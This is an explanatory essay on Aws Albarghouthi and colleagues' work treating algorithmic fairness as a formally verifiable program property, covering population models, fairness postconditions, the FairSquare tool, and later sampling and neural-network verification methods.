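# Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues on fairness as a program property

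## The 2016 proposal and the ideas behind it

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who should get a loan, are just. Program verification is an older branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish that software behaves as intended. In 2016 Aws Albarghouthi, Loris D'Antoni, Samuel Drews and Aditya Nori combined the two in a short workshop paper, *Fairness as a Program Property*. The paper considers decision-making programs, which take a person's attributes and return a decision such as "hire" or "reject". These programs may be written by a person or produced by a learning algorithm. The paper proposes treating fairness as another property of such programs, to be stated formally and then proved or disproved. Any such proof is relative to a population model, a small program that describes the people the decisions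 are about.

Three of the four worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to his curriculum vitae, Albarghouthi received a doctorate in software verification from Toronto in 2014 and became an assistant professor at Wisconsin in 2015. D'Antoni taught in the same department, and they both supervised Drews, then a doctoral student. Nori, at Microsoft Research, had written with Albarghouthi on program analysis in 2012. He had also worked on probabilistic programming, the design of languages in which a program can draw random values. This work mattered because the population model is such a program.

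The idea is some months older than the paper. In an email of 7 March 2016, *PL Seminar tomorrow*, Albarghouthi invited colleagues to a talk called "Proving that Programs Do not Discriminate". The example was already hiring, and the task was to prove that a program hires minority applicants with a probability very close to that for majority applicants. Albarghouthi also jokingly asked whether the techniques would "usher in a new era of fairness and equality for all". In October, the four posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv. They had written it for the third workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), which met in New York on 18 November 2016.

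### The debate they entered

The workshop series grew out of public worry. In NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers of the 2014 meeting cited a White House review from that year, which raised the concern that data-driven decisions could discriminate. Two years later, in FATML's *CALL FOR PAPERS* (2016), the organisers wrote of fears among policymakers, regulators and advocates. By then there was also a notorious case, ProPublica's May 2016 investigation of software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Smith (2017) recounts in *UW-Madison researchers tackle bias in algorithms* that the reporters found black people almost twice as likely as white people to receive a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. The company behind the software disputed their conclusions.

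In undated slides on the project, Nori lists the questions that different disciplines were asking about fairness. Theoreticians asked how to formalise it, machine-learning researchers asked how to learn fair models, security and privacy researchers asked how to detect bias in black-box algorithms, and legal scholars asked how regulation should work. The group's question was "How do we prove that a program does not discriminate?"

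The proposal departs from two existing approaches. In one, machine-learning researchers looked for ways to train classifiers that would be fair under a chosen definition. A classifier is a program that a learning algorithm builds from past examples and that sorts new cases into categories. In the other, auditors tested programs without seeing the code, by feeding them inputs and comparing the outputs. Themis, a tool that Route Fifty (2017) described a year later, takes the auditors' approach. It runs a program many times with varied inputs so that a user can find out, for instance, whether changing a defendant's race changes a recommendation on bail.

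According to Albarghouthi and colleagues, existing definitions classed a program as fair or unfair on a particular dataset. This kind of fairness is easy to check by counting outcomes, but the dataset may not resemble the population of interest. A mortgage program might be fair to one set of applicants and unfair to another.

### What it means to verify a program

A verifier needs three things. The precondition is what one assumes about the program's inputs. Then comes the program itself. The postcondition is what must hold of the results. Computer scientists write the three together as a Hoare triple, after the logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969:

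$$\{P\}\;\; C\;\; \{Q\}$$

*Fairness, Correctness, and Automation* (Drews, 2020), the dissertation that came out of this line of work, gives the reading that if P is true and the code C runs, then Q will be true afterwards.

Albarghouthi's textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), has about the smallest example possible:

$$\{x \leq 0.1\}\;\; r \leftarrow x + 1\;\; \{r \leq 1\}$$

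The triple with precondition x ≤ 0.1, program r = x + 1 and postcondition r ≤ 1 is false, because x = 0.1 gives r = 1.1. Verification researchers call such an input a counterexample, and here every x above 0 and up to 0.1 is one. A tester who tries only x = −5, x = −1 and x = 0 would miss them, since the results are −4, 0 and 1, which all pass. Weakening the postcondition to r ≤ 1.1 makes the triple true. Adding 1 to both sides of x ≤ 0.1 proves this for infinitely many values of x, which no amount of testing could do.

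This is the attraction of proof over testing, but a proof establishes only the triple that someone wrote down. If the precondition misdescribes the inputs, or the postcondition fails to capture what people wanted, the proof may be correct but useless. In the textbook, Albarghouthi sides with the verification researchers who hold that specification is harder than verification and that "the hard part is asking the right questions". His example is a neural network that steers an aircraft away from collisions. Writing good properties for it requires a domain expert, and some may still be missed. Fairness looks even harder to specify, since there is no agreed expert to consult. Drews raised this difficulty with Smith by asking, "Who decides what's fair?"

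### From division by zero to discrimination

Verification tools commonly check that a program never divides by zero or overflows an integer. They do this statically, by analysing the program's text instead of running it on examples. Albarghouthi and colleagues' central idea was to treat fairness the same way. They wanted to examine the code of, say, a hiring program and prove either that it is fair or that it is not. Doing so means finding a counterpart in the fairness debate for each part of the triple.

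Albarghouthi and colleagues describe the population with a probability distribution, which serves as the precondition. A precondition is ordinarily a logical statement that each input either meets or fails, such as the paper's example that no input is both a woman and a priest. Such a statement excludes some people but doesn't specify how common the remaining ones are, and fairness between groups depends on that. A distribution can specify, for example, that half of the inputs are women, or that ages follow a bell curve centered on 18 with a standard deviation of 5. They write the distribution as a probabilistic program that generates one random member of the population each time it runs.

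The proposal treats the classifier as the program to be verified. Decision trees, linear support vector machines (which add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a threshold) and simple neural networks can all be written as assignments, arithmetic and if-then branches. Most classifiers contain no loops, which are the hardest construct for a verifier, so in that one respect they are easier to verify than ordinary software. In a May 2017 blog post, *Fairification*, Albarghouthi also included database queries written by a data scientist and scripts that encode a vice-president's judgment.

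The fairness definition becomes the postcondition. It may demand group fairness, under which a protected group receives the good outcome at nearly the rate of everyone else, or individual fairness, under which similar people receive similar decisions. The authors took no side between them. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, stated outright that they did not mean to add to the debate over definitions, and wrote the whole question as one triple:

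$$\{v \sim P_{pre}\}\;\; r \leftarrow P_{dec}(v)\;\; \{post\}$$

The decision-making program takes a person v, drawn from the population model, and returns a result r. The probabilities of the results must satisfy the fairness condition *post*.

In a hiring example from the workshop paper, whether the program is fair depends heavily on the precondition, which is a model of the population. The program returns "hire" for anyone from a top-five college, and for anyone whose years of experience minus college rank come to more than −5. It never reads the applicant's ethnicity. An applicant with ten years of experience from the college ranked 12th scores −2 and is hired. But the population model adds five places to the college rank of every member of the protected group, to represent unequal access to highly ranked colleges. As a member of that group, the same applicant would come from the college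 ranked 17th, score −7 and be rejected. Reading the hiring program alone would not reveal this disadvantage, because it results from applying the program to a population in which college rank differs by group.

The analogy with division by zero holds for the form of the question but is weaker in at least two places. If a program can divide by zero, some particular input makes it crash. Group fairness concerns proportions, so no single applicant can show that a program violates it. Albarghouthi and colleagues acknowledged that it might be hard to explain why a program returns the good outcome for 40% of minority inputs and 70% of majority ones. The precondition is also different. An engineer can often stipulate which inputs a piece of software has to handle, but someone has to estimate what a population looks like, and a proof based on a bad estimate is about the wrong population. The researchers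 imagined that a government agency might publish a population model, perhaps built from census data, and that organisations would have to measure their programs against it. Others could then criticise the model's assumptions, but the model could still be unrepresentative, just as a dataset can be.

The verifier also has a practical drawback because it needs the code. Smith notes that companies selling decision-making software are typically not eager to share how it works, and that an outside auditor with a tool like Themis can work without their help.

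### How the authors presented the idea

Albarghouthi gave the talk "Proving that Programs do not Discriminate" at Facebook, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Pennsylvania in the autumn of 2016. By May 2017 it had a new title, "The FairSquare Project: Countering Programs that Discriminate", after FairSquare, the group's tool for proving a program fair or unfair under a population model. In the abstract for *The Fairsquare project*, a seminar at Wisconsin on 12 September 2017, Albarghouthi also announced tools for synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a specification, as well as verification. In *Program fairness and transparency*, a talk at Oxford on 2 May 2018, Nori related the work to a broader change in which programmers increasingly build software from data. Nori presented it alongside a method for making decisions transparent that draws on Judea Pearl's theory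 of causation.

Albarghouthi states the belief behind this work most plainly in the 2017 blog post. He calls algorithmic unfairness alarming, but finds a "silver lining" in the move to automated decisions: "We can rigorously reason about programs, debug them, and fix them." He implies a contrast with human decision-makers, whose reasoning nobody can inspect line by line or patch. This seems right as far as it goes, but it presupposes that the people doing the reasoning have the code and have settled on what to prove. Albarghouthi recognized that the second could not be taken for granted. After writing down a single condition on hiring rates in the same post, he joked that it left "no room for philosophy". He later told a reporter for Xconomy's *Moonshot Insights Bets on Algorithms to Address Biases in Hiring* (2018) that there was no really straightforward definition of fairness for algorithms.

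Fairness was also one of several applications of a general research programme. Albarghouthi's research page of March 2018, *Future Reasoning*, lists it beside privacy, data analysis, human–robot interaction and deep learning for software development, and describes FairSquare's tasks as verifying that programs are fair, synthesising fair ones and explaining their behaviour. Albarghouthi still opened a talk at the University of Maryland on 7 October 2019, *Privacy and Automated Verification*, by asking how to make sure that algorithms are fair, but most of the technical material concerned differential privacy, which adds random noise to an analysis so that it reveals little about any one person. According to the abstract of the group's roughly $1 million National Science Foundation grant, reproduced on Grantome, the methods would focus on fairness and also extend the reach of verification in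 general.

The first stand-alone fairness conference, which succeeded the workshops in 2018, had a track for programming languages and databases, and FAccT lists Albarghouthi as one of the track's three chairs. Few researchers seem to have taken up this work, though. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, a 2021 survey, restates the 2016 framing almost unchanged and calls fairness verification a difficult and "less investigated" topic.

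### Timeline

- October 2016: the four authors post the workshop paper, which already reports proofs and disproofs of group fairness for classifiers learned from real data.
- July 2017: Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews publish *Repairing Decision-making Programs under Uncertainty*, on turning an unfair program into a fair one that behaves much like it.
- October 2017: all four publish the full account of their tool, *FairSquare* (2017).
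- January 2019: Albarghouthi and Vinitsky, in *Fairness-Aware Programming* (2019), turn to monitoring fairness while a program is in use.
- December 2020: Drews defends the dissertation, which joins the work on proof and repair to a study of tampered training data.

Albarghouthi later turned from the finished program to the data behind it. In a January 2023 keynote, *What Can Program Analysis Say About Data Bias?*, he supposed that a dataset might be biased in some specified way and asked whether a decision-tree learner would give a particular person the same prediction on every dataset that the bias allows. Such a proof still covers infinitely many cases, but it certifies the stability of one person's prediction rather than comparing rates between groups. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which Albarghouthi and D'Antoni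 co-wrote, studied how people view the fairness of a situation in which several equally accurate models disagree. In June 2026 it was the newest fairness paper on Albarghouthi's University of Wisconsin–Madison home page. The 2026 paper and keynote listed under his name on the conference site Researchr are about quantum computing.

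## Stating a fairness question formally

Stating a fairness question formally means choosing how to write down the decision-making program, the population model and the postcondition, and a different choice for any of these can change whether the same software is judged fair.

### The program and the population model

Albarghouthi and colleagues chose a very small language for decision-making programs. A statement can assign the result of some arithmetic to a variable, draw a variable at random from a distribution, or branch on a condition. Every variable holds a real number, so the analyst must code categories such as sex as numbers. A programmer can express a loop with a fixed number of rounds by writing out each round, but cannot express a loop that runs until some condition holds.

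That is enough for the classifiers mentioned earlier, including small neural networks. In a common design, each unit of a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't, which requires only a sum and a branch. Because the language is so small, one finite formula can describe everything a program might do, and the automatic check depends on that formula.

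The population model is written in the same language but relies mainly on random draws. Each draw is independent of the others and comes from a distribution with fixed settings, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a given mean and standard deviation. Real attributes are rarely independent, so the modeller then relates them using ordinary assignments. For incomes that rise with age, the model could draw an age, draw a random deviation centred on zero, and add the deviation to an amount calculated from the age.

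A list of past applicants would be simpler to use than a population model. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, computed their probabilities from a given dataset, and noted that this ignores both the wider population and statistical significance. Suppose a firm hires 20 of 40 majority applicants and 4 of 10 minority applicants. The minority hiring rate is 0.8 times the majority rate, which counts as disparate impact under their definition. One more minority hire would raise the ratio to 1. A population model removes this kind of noise from the result, but someone still has to estimate the model, usually from data.

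### Group fairness and the four-fifths rule

The postcondition is an inequality over the probabilities of outcomes, or several such inequalities joined by "and" or "not". For group fairness it is:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{hire} \mid \text{minority}]}{\Pr[\text{hire} \mid \text{not minority}]} > 1 - \epsilon$$

The left side is the fairness ratio, and ε is the shortfall the analyst will tolerate. Albarghouthi and colleagues took this condition from Feldman and colleagues, who had adapted it from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required high school diplomas and intelligence tests, which disadvantaged Black employees and had little to do with job performance. The case led to the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers rules that look neutral but affect one group much more than another.

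The usual standard is the four-fifths rule in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that under this rule, a group suffers disparate impact if its selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Setting ε to 0.2 gives Feldman and colleagues' version of the test. Albarghouthi and colleagues set ε to 0.1 in their hiring example, so the ratio has to exceed 0.9.

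### The hiring example by hand

The population model in that example makes three random draws. The numbers in brackets are the mean and the standard deviation:

$$\text{ethnicity} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 10) \qquad \text{rank} \sim \mathcal{N}(25, 10) \qquad \text{experience} \sim \mathcal{N}(10, 5)$$

Anyone whose ethnicity value is above 10 belongs to the protected group, which makes up about 16% of the population. The model then adds the five places to that person's college rank, and the program hires a person if

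$$\text{rank} \leq 5 \quad \text{or} \quad \text{experience} - \text{rank} > -5$$

The top-five rule hardly affects the answer, because anyone from a top-five college with any experience already passes the other test. The score alone, experience minus rank, therefore gives a close approximation. The difference between two independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. Its mean is the difference between their means, and its standard deviation here is √(5² + 10²), or about 11.18. The last step is to look up how much of this distribution lies above the cut-off of −5.

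| | Majority | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10 − 25 = −15 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Distance up to the cut-off | 10 | 15 |
| The same in standard deviations | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| Share that the program hires | 18.6% | 9.0% |

The fairness ratio is 9.0 / 18.6, or about 0.48, so the program fails the 0.9 threshold. It would also fail the four-fifths rule.

It does so without reading ethnicity. Leaving out the sensitive attribute does not make a program fair, because other attributes can stand in for it. Drews calls these "proxy" features, and college rank is the proxy here.

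Feldman and colleagues made the idea of a proxy precise by measuring how well someone could guess a person's group from the remaining information. They score the guesses by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups, so a coin flip scores 50%. Suppose a guesser sees only the hiring decisions and guesses that everyone with a job offer is in the majority and everyone else is in the minority. The guesser is wrong about 81.4% of the majority and 9.0% of the minority, for a balanced error rate of 45.2%, barely better than a coin flip. It follows from their proof that a program breaks the four-fifths rule whenever this guesser's rate is at or below ½ − β/8, where β is the share of the protected group that gets the good outcome. Here β is 0.09, so the threshold is 48.9% and the program breaks the rule. When a program hires few people, it can break the rule even if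 its decisions reveal little about ethnicity.

### Other postconditions for the same program

An employer might object that the ratio lumps together applicants who can do the job and applicants who can't. Albarghouthi and colleagues offer a version limited to qualified people:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{hire} \mid \text{minority and qualified}]}{\Pr[\text{hire} \mid \text{not minority and qualified}]} > 1 - \epsilon$$

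This seems reasonable, but the result now depends on how "qualified" is defined. Suppose the employer counts applicants as qualified if their experience minus their college rank is above −5. The program hires everyone who meets that definition, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the same program passes. The formula doesn't check whether the definition reflects the needs of the job or just repeats the rule being tested.

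Individual fairness drops groups altogether:

$$\Pr[r_1 = r_2 \mid v_1 \sim v_2] > 1 - \epsilon$$

Here v₁ and v₂ are two people, r₁ and r₂ are the decisions about them, and ∼ means "is similar to". The probabilistic definition lets a small share of similar pairs receive different decisions. The classic definition, which Drews attributes to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, is stricter because it applies to every pair. It assumes a measure of distance between people and another between outcomes, and requires that the distance between any two people's outcomes be no greater than the distance between the people.

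Individual fairness is a hyperproperty, a property that compares two or more runs of a program. Group fairness also depends on many runs, but each run can be classified separately by whether it involves a minority applicant who receives a job offer. The probability of this event is the share of runs in which it occurs. For individual fairness, the event is defined on a pair of runs because it depends on whether their decisions are the same.

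The standard solution is self-composition. The analyst copies the population model and the decision-making program, renames every variable in the copies, and joins all four pieces into one program. A single run of this program draws two people and makes two decisions, so "r₁ equals r₂" becomes an event with an ordinary probability. This makes the calculation harder. In the hiring example, the number of random draws goes from three to six.

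Someone also has to define which applicants count as similar. Of two applicants with ten years of experience, the one from the college ranked 14th scores −4 and gets the job, while the one from the college ranked 15th scores −5 and doesn't. Any program with a cut-off will split some pairs like this, and ε determines how many are acceptable.

The harder choice is how the definition of "similar" should treat the five places that the model adds to the protected group's college rank. If "similar" means having the same college rank and experience, the hiring program always treats similar people of different ethnicities alike, even though its fairness ratio is 0.48. If it means having the same rank and experience before the model adds the five places, the program often treats similar people differently. The right definition depends on whether one sees college rank as a sign of merit or as a result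 of unequal access, which can't be determined from the code.

### What the ratio lets through

The group-fairness condition sets a minimum for the ratio but no maximum. A program that hired every minority applicant and 1% of everyone else would have a ratio of 100 and pass. Albarghouthi and colleagues fix this by also requiring the reciprocal of the ratio to exceed 1 − ε, and they call the combined condition demographic parity. With ε at 0.1, it keeps the ratio between 0.9 and about 1.11. The four-fifths rule doesn't have this gap, because it compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate.

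A program can easily satisfy even the two-sided condition in unhelpful ways. If it ignored every application and decided by coin toss, its ratio would be 1. The ratio is undefined for a program that hires nobody, because computing it would require dividing by zero, and the framework excludes such cases by assumption.

Albarghouthi and colleagues also change their own example to multiply experience by five before subtracting college rank, and the program then passes at 0.9. The same hand calculation gives hiring rates of about 87% for the majority and 82% for the protected group, a ratio of 0.95. But the original program hired roughly one applicant in six, and the new one hires six in seven. If the employer raised the cut-off to hire only as many people as before, the ratio would drop to about 0.7 and the program would fail again. So the extra weight on experience helps, but much of the improvement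 comes from hiring almost everyone. An employer with a fixed number of jobs would need to add a limit on the overall hiring rate to the postcondition, which the language allows.

### The dispute over definitions

Choosing a postcondition is harder because reasonable ones often can't all be satisfied at once, as Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their result explains much of the dispute over the software for predicting reoffending that ProPublica investigated. The journalists objected that its error rates differed by race, and the company replied that it was equally accurate for both groups.

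An invented example shows how both sides can have a point. Suppose that people labeled "high risk" have an 80% chance of reoffending in either group, and people labeled "low risk" have a 20% chance. In a group of 100 where 50 people reoffend, the tool must label 50 people high risk. Ten of them do not reoffend, so 20% of the group's 50 non-reoffenders are labeled high risk. In a group of 100 where 32 people reoffend, the tool must label 20 people high risk. Four of them do not reoffend, which is about 6% of the group's 68 non-reoffenders. The label means the same thing in both groups, but non-reoffenders in the first group are more than three times as likely to be labeled high risk. No adjustment can remove this conflict except in special cases, such as equal rates of reoffending or perfect prediction.

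Kleinberg and colleagues' paper appeared a month before the workshop paper and concerns risk scores, not verification. Albarghouthi and colleagues took no side in the wider dispute. They responded to it by offering automated reasoning about whichever definition of fairness one prefers.

This is a good reply to conflicting definitions of fairness. An analyst could write both sides' conditions as postconditions for the same risk tool, provided that the population model also generates whether each person reoffends. The verifier might then prove one condition and disprove the other. That would at least turn a vague argument about whether the tool is fair into a specific one about which condition matters more, though it would not settle who gets to decide.

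### The dispute over abstraction

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) raise a more basic objection in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that treating it as a property of the tools inside them is an "abstraction error". They do not cite Albarghouthi and colleagues, and they say they are criticizing the field's general method, not individual contributions. But they discuss Feldman and colleagues' formula by name, and two of them, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, co-wrote the paper it comes from. Their criticism therefore also applies to the 2016 proposal, which borrowed that formula.

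Part of their case concerns where the analyst draws the boundary. A risk tool might come with a guarantee about racial disparities, but judges follow its recommendations only some of the time, and the guarantee doesn't cover what they do instead. Similarly, if hiring managers turned down one in ten of the minority applicants that the reweighted program recommends, and none of the other applicants it recommends, the ratio would drop from 0.95 to about 0.85. That is below the threshold, although the proof about the program would still be correct.

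This part of the objection seems answerable in principle. The framework already allows random draws, so an analyst could add the managers' behaviour to the program and verify the combination. Selbst and colleagues themselves recommend drawing the boundary to include at least one social element as well as the technical ones. This would be difficult in practice because someone would have to estimate how managers behave, and their behaviour may change once the software is introduced.

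Their other main argument is harder to accommodate. They hold that fairness is partly procedural, and that a formula over outcomes misses this. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. The four-fifths rule is also only the first step in a disparate-impact case. The employer can respond that the test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. A postcondition about hiring rates captures only the first step. In this respect, Albarghouthi and colleagues' framework is less neutral than their reply suggests. It allows any definition expressed through probabilities of outcomes, but that requirement excludes some of what people mean by fairness.

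Selbst and colleagues add that definitions of fairness are politically contested and change over time, so fixing one in code means taking sides. The four-fifths rule is now an example. In June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's interpretations of the law, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of it. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind the guidelines went to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. If the guidelines are rescinded, a verifier could still prove that a ratio exceeds 0.8, but anyone who chose that threshold because the government recommended it would need another reason for using it.

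## Checking the property

The hiring rates of 18.6% and 9.0% came from a shortcut for Gaussians that does not work for most programs. A decision tree with 44 branches or even a small neural network divides the population into irregular regions, and usually no simple formula gives the probability of a region. FairSquare needed a procedure that works on all of these programs and still produces a proof.

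### From two programs to one region

The tool first rewrites the fairness condition so that it contains only plain probabilities:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{hire and minority}]\,/\,\Pr[\text{minority}]}{\Pr[\text{hire and majority}]\,/\,\Pr[\text{majority}]} > 0.9$$

Pr[hire and majority], for example, is the chance that a random applicant belongs to the majority and gets the job. The majority makes up 84.1% of the population and the program hires 18.6% of the majority, so this probability should be about 0.156.

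FairSquare joins the two programs by feeding the output of the population model into the hiring program, and translates the result into a single logical formula. An assignment becomes an equation and a branch becomes an if-then statement. Each random draw becomes a variable that can take any value, and the tool keeps a separate list of the distributions for later. Writing rank′ for the college rank after the model has added any places, the hiring example becomes:

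$$(\text{ethnicity} > 10 \Rightarrow \text{rank}' = \text{rank} + 5) \;\wedge\; (\text{ethnicity} \leq 10 \Rightarrow \text{rank}' = \text{rank})$$

$$\wedge\; (\text{hire} \Leftrightarrow \text{rank}' \leq 5 \,\vee\, \text{experience} - \text{rank}' > -5)$$

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ⇔ means "exactly when". The tool adds the event of interest, that the applicant is in the majority and gets the job. It then eliminates every variable that the programs calculate, which leaves a condition on the three random draws alone:

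$$\text{ethnicity} \leq 10 \;\wedge\; (\text{rank} \leq 5 \,\vee\, \text{experience} - \text{rank} > -5)$$

Three numbers fix everything that happens in a run, so each possible run is a point in three-dimensional space, and the formula picks out a region of that space. The region's ordinary volume is infinite, because some of its sides go on forever. What matters is its weighted volume, which counts each part of the region according to how likely the draws are to land there:

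$$\Pr[\text{hire and majority}] = \int_{\varphi} p_{\text{eth}}\; p_{\text{rank}}\; p_{\text{exp}}$$

In this geometric form of the fairness question, φ stands for the region and each p for the bell curve of one draw.

### Filling the region with boxes

Computing the exact volume of even a single convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, which is generally harder than finding one. A program with many branches can produce a region made of many polytopes, and the bell-curve weights make the integral harder. Probabilistic programming languages usually avoid the exact calculation by using random simulation. But Albarghouthi and colleagues pointed out that the usual simulation methods approach the right answer without guaranteeing how close they are, so they can't provide a proof.

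Boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the exception, because each draw has to fall between two fixed numbers. The draws are independent, so the probability of the box is the product of three simple probabilities. For example, majority applicants with a college rank of at most 15 and more than 10 years of experience all score above −5, so their box lies wholly inside the region. The box's probability is 0.841 × 0.159 × 0.5, or about 0.067, so the region's probability is at least that.

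To find boxes, FairSquare uses an SMT solver, a tool that decides whether a formula combining logic and arithmetic can be satisfied. The unknowns are the edges of a box, and the formula requires every point between those edges to lie in the region. For the hiring program, this only requires testing the least favourable corner, which has the worst college and the least experience. Whenever the solver returns a box, FairSquare adds a constraint that the next one must lie entirely to one side of it in at least one dimension, because overlapping boxes would count some applicants twice.

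Boxes outside the region work the same way. Their total probability, subtracted from 1, gives an upper bound. Seven boxes chosen by hand show the two bounds closing in:

| Box | Probability | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| Inside: majority, rank up to 15, experience above 10 | 0.067 | at least 0.067 |
| Inside: majority, rank 15 to 20, experience above 15 | 0.020 | at least 0.087 |
| Inside: majority, rank up to 10, experience 5 to 10 | 0.019 | at least 0.106 |
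| Outside: the whole protected group | 0.159 | at most 0.841 |
| Outside: majority, rank above 15, experience up to 10 | 0.354 | at most 0.487 |
| Outside: majority, rank above 20, experience 10 to 15 | 0.199 | at most 0.289 |
| Outside: majority, rank 10 to 15, experience up to 5 | 0.012 | at most 0.277 |

No finite number of boxes can fill the region exactly, because its boundary is slanted and boxes leave gaps along it. But the tool only has to decide whether an inequality holds. The three inside boxes already show that the majority's hiring rate is at least 12.6% (0.106 / 0.841). The tool can therefore prove the program unfair at the 0.9 threshold by showing that the protected group's rate is at most 0.9 × 12.6%, or 11.3%. The actual rate is 9.0%, so a few more boxes for that group would finish the proof, even though the lower bound of 0.106 is only about two-thirds of the true value,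 0.156.

Without guidance, the solver might endlessly return tiny boxes that cover almost nobody, such as applicants with 60 years of experience. FairSquare therefore approximates each bell curve with a five-step staircase. The area under a staircase is simple enough to include in the formula, so the tool can require boxes above a minimum size and lower that minimum when none are left. It also stretches each box, one dimension at a time, until it reaches the edge of the region. The staircases only guide the search. The tool calculates each box's probability from the true distribution and rounds it down, so a poor approximation slows the proof but can't make it wrong.

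### The certificate and the guarantee

Albarghouthi and colleagues proposed that the boxes serve as a certificate after the tool stops. An employer could hand over the list of boxes, and a regulator could confirm that each one lies where it should, that none overlap, and that the probabilities add up to what the employer claims. The regulator would need the program and the population model but wouldn't have to trust FairSquare or the solver. The certificate partly makes up for the lack of a counterexample in group fairness because it proves that the hiring rates differ, though a list of several hundred boxes doesn't explain why.

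Albarghouthi and colleagues proved that the bounds converge on the exact probabilities, provided the search eventually covers the whole space. So, given enough time, FairSquare will reach a correct verdict unless the fairness ratio exactly equals the threshold. In that case the bounds close in on the threshold from both sides forever without crossing it. An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but checking a ratio very close to the threshold can also take a very long time, and the theorem puts no limit on how long.

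### What FairSquare could solve in 2017

Albarghouthi and colleagues trained four decision trees, four support vector machines and three neural networks on the Adult dataset, a standard source for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They also made versions of two of these programs that they adjusted by hand to favour women, bringing the total to thirteen. They then checked whether each program gave women the "high income" result at more than 0.85 times the rate for men.

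They paired each program with three population models, also built from the data. One treated all attributes as independent. Another was a Bayesian network, which lets some attributes depend on others, and the last was the same network with an added rule relating two attributes. This gave 39 problems, each with a 900-second time limit. FairSquare solved 32, proving the program fair in 21 and unfair in 11. Some programs were fair under one population model and unfair under another.

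The effort varied widely. A tree with four conditions took under two seconds and ten calls to the solver when the attributes were independent. A tree with 44 conditions took almost twelve minutes and 406 calls under the most complicated population model. FairSquare failed under every population model on a support vector machine with six attributes and on a neural network with three inputs and two hidden units. The demonstration was on toy models, since networks in practical use at the time had millions of units.

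FairSquare still solved more of these problems than the two other tools the group ran that offer exact guarantees. PSI is designed to derive a formula for the whole distribution of results, and VC also uses boxes but handles one path through the program at a time. Under the plain Bayesian network, FairSquare solved 11 of the 13 problems, while PSI and VC solved three each, all decision trees. With the extra rule, PSI and VC solved none. Conditions that combine several attributes seem to have been the main obstacle, since they produce slanted boundaries and integrals with no closed form.

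VC did better than FairSquare, however, on VC's own test programs. Some of these have thousands of paths, and VC could bound their probabilities within two hours. After two hours, FairSquare was still eliminating variables from the formula and had not found any boxes. Its method suits classifiers with a modest number of branches, which are only some of the programs its small language can express.

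### Sampling instead of proof

Two years later, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, kept the population model and the fairness conditions but allowed some chance of a wrong verdict. Their tool, VeriFair, draws random people from each group, runs the program on them and counts the good outcomes. The user sets the acceptable chance of error, and the tool samples until its estimates are precise enough.

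VeriFair uses adaptive concentration inequalities to determine when to stop sampling. These bounds remain valid however often one checks the result. Ordinary statistical bounds hold only when the number of samples is fixed in advance. If someone checks after every batch and stops when the result looks conclusive, each check is another chance to reach a wrong conclusion, so the real error rate is higher than the stated one.

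With an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair finished each of the 39 FairSquare problems within 200 seconds. FairSquare, rerun on the same machine, timed out on four. VeriFair was faster on 30 of the 39, and the two tools gave the same result whenever both gave an answer. FairSquare was faster on some easy problems. It proved one decision tree fair in 4 seconds, while VeriFair took two minutes and drew almost 1.8 million samples.

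The bigger difference was in scale. The largest network in FairSquare's tests had 37 parameters, including those of the population model. Bastani and colleagues tested VeriFair on a network that recognises drawings of dogs. Their population model was a second network that generates such drawings in the style of people from the United States or from elsewhere. Together the two networks had about 16 million parameters. With the threshold at 0.85, VeriFair took 606 seconds and 28,000 samples to find the classifier unfair, again with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The classifier recognised the foreign drawings only about 0.59 times as often as the American ones.

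They then moved the threshold closer to that ratio, which showed how long checking can take when the two are nearly equal. The tool needed 84 hours at a threshold of 0.60 and had not produced an answer after 96 hours at 0.59.

VeriFair's lack of certainty matters little, because a one-in-ten-billion chance of error is tiny compared with the chance that the population model is wrong. VeriFair also works without access to the code, as Themis does. The lack of a certificate is a more serious drawback. A sceptic can recheck a list of boxes, but rechecking a sampling result means trusting the auditor's random draws or repeating the test. Sampling is also inefficient for rare groups, because VeriFair discards every randomly drawn person outside the group in question.

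### Faster proofs for neural networks

Proof has since caught up somewhat. The closest successor to FairSquare is the algorithm in Boetius, Leue and Sutter's *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). It keeps the population model, the boxes and the two closing bounds, but drops the SMT solver. The algorithm starts with one box that covers everything and calculates the lowest and highest score the network could give inside it. If every score means "hire", the box counts towards the lower bound, and if every score means "reject", it counts towards the upper bound. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the box in two and tries again.

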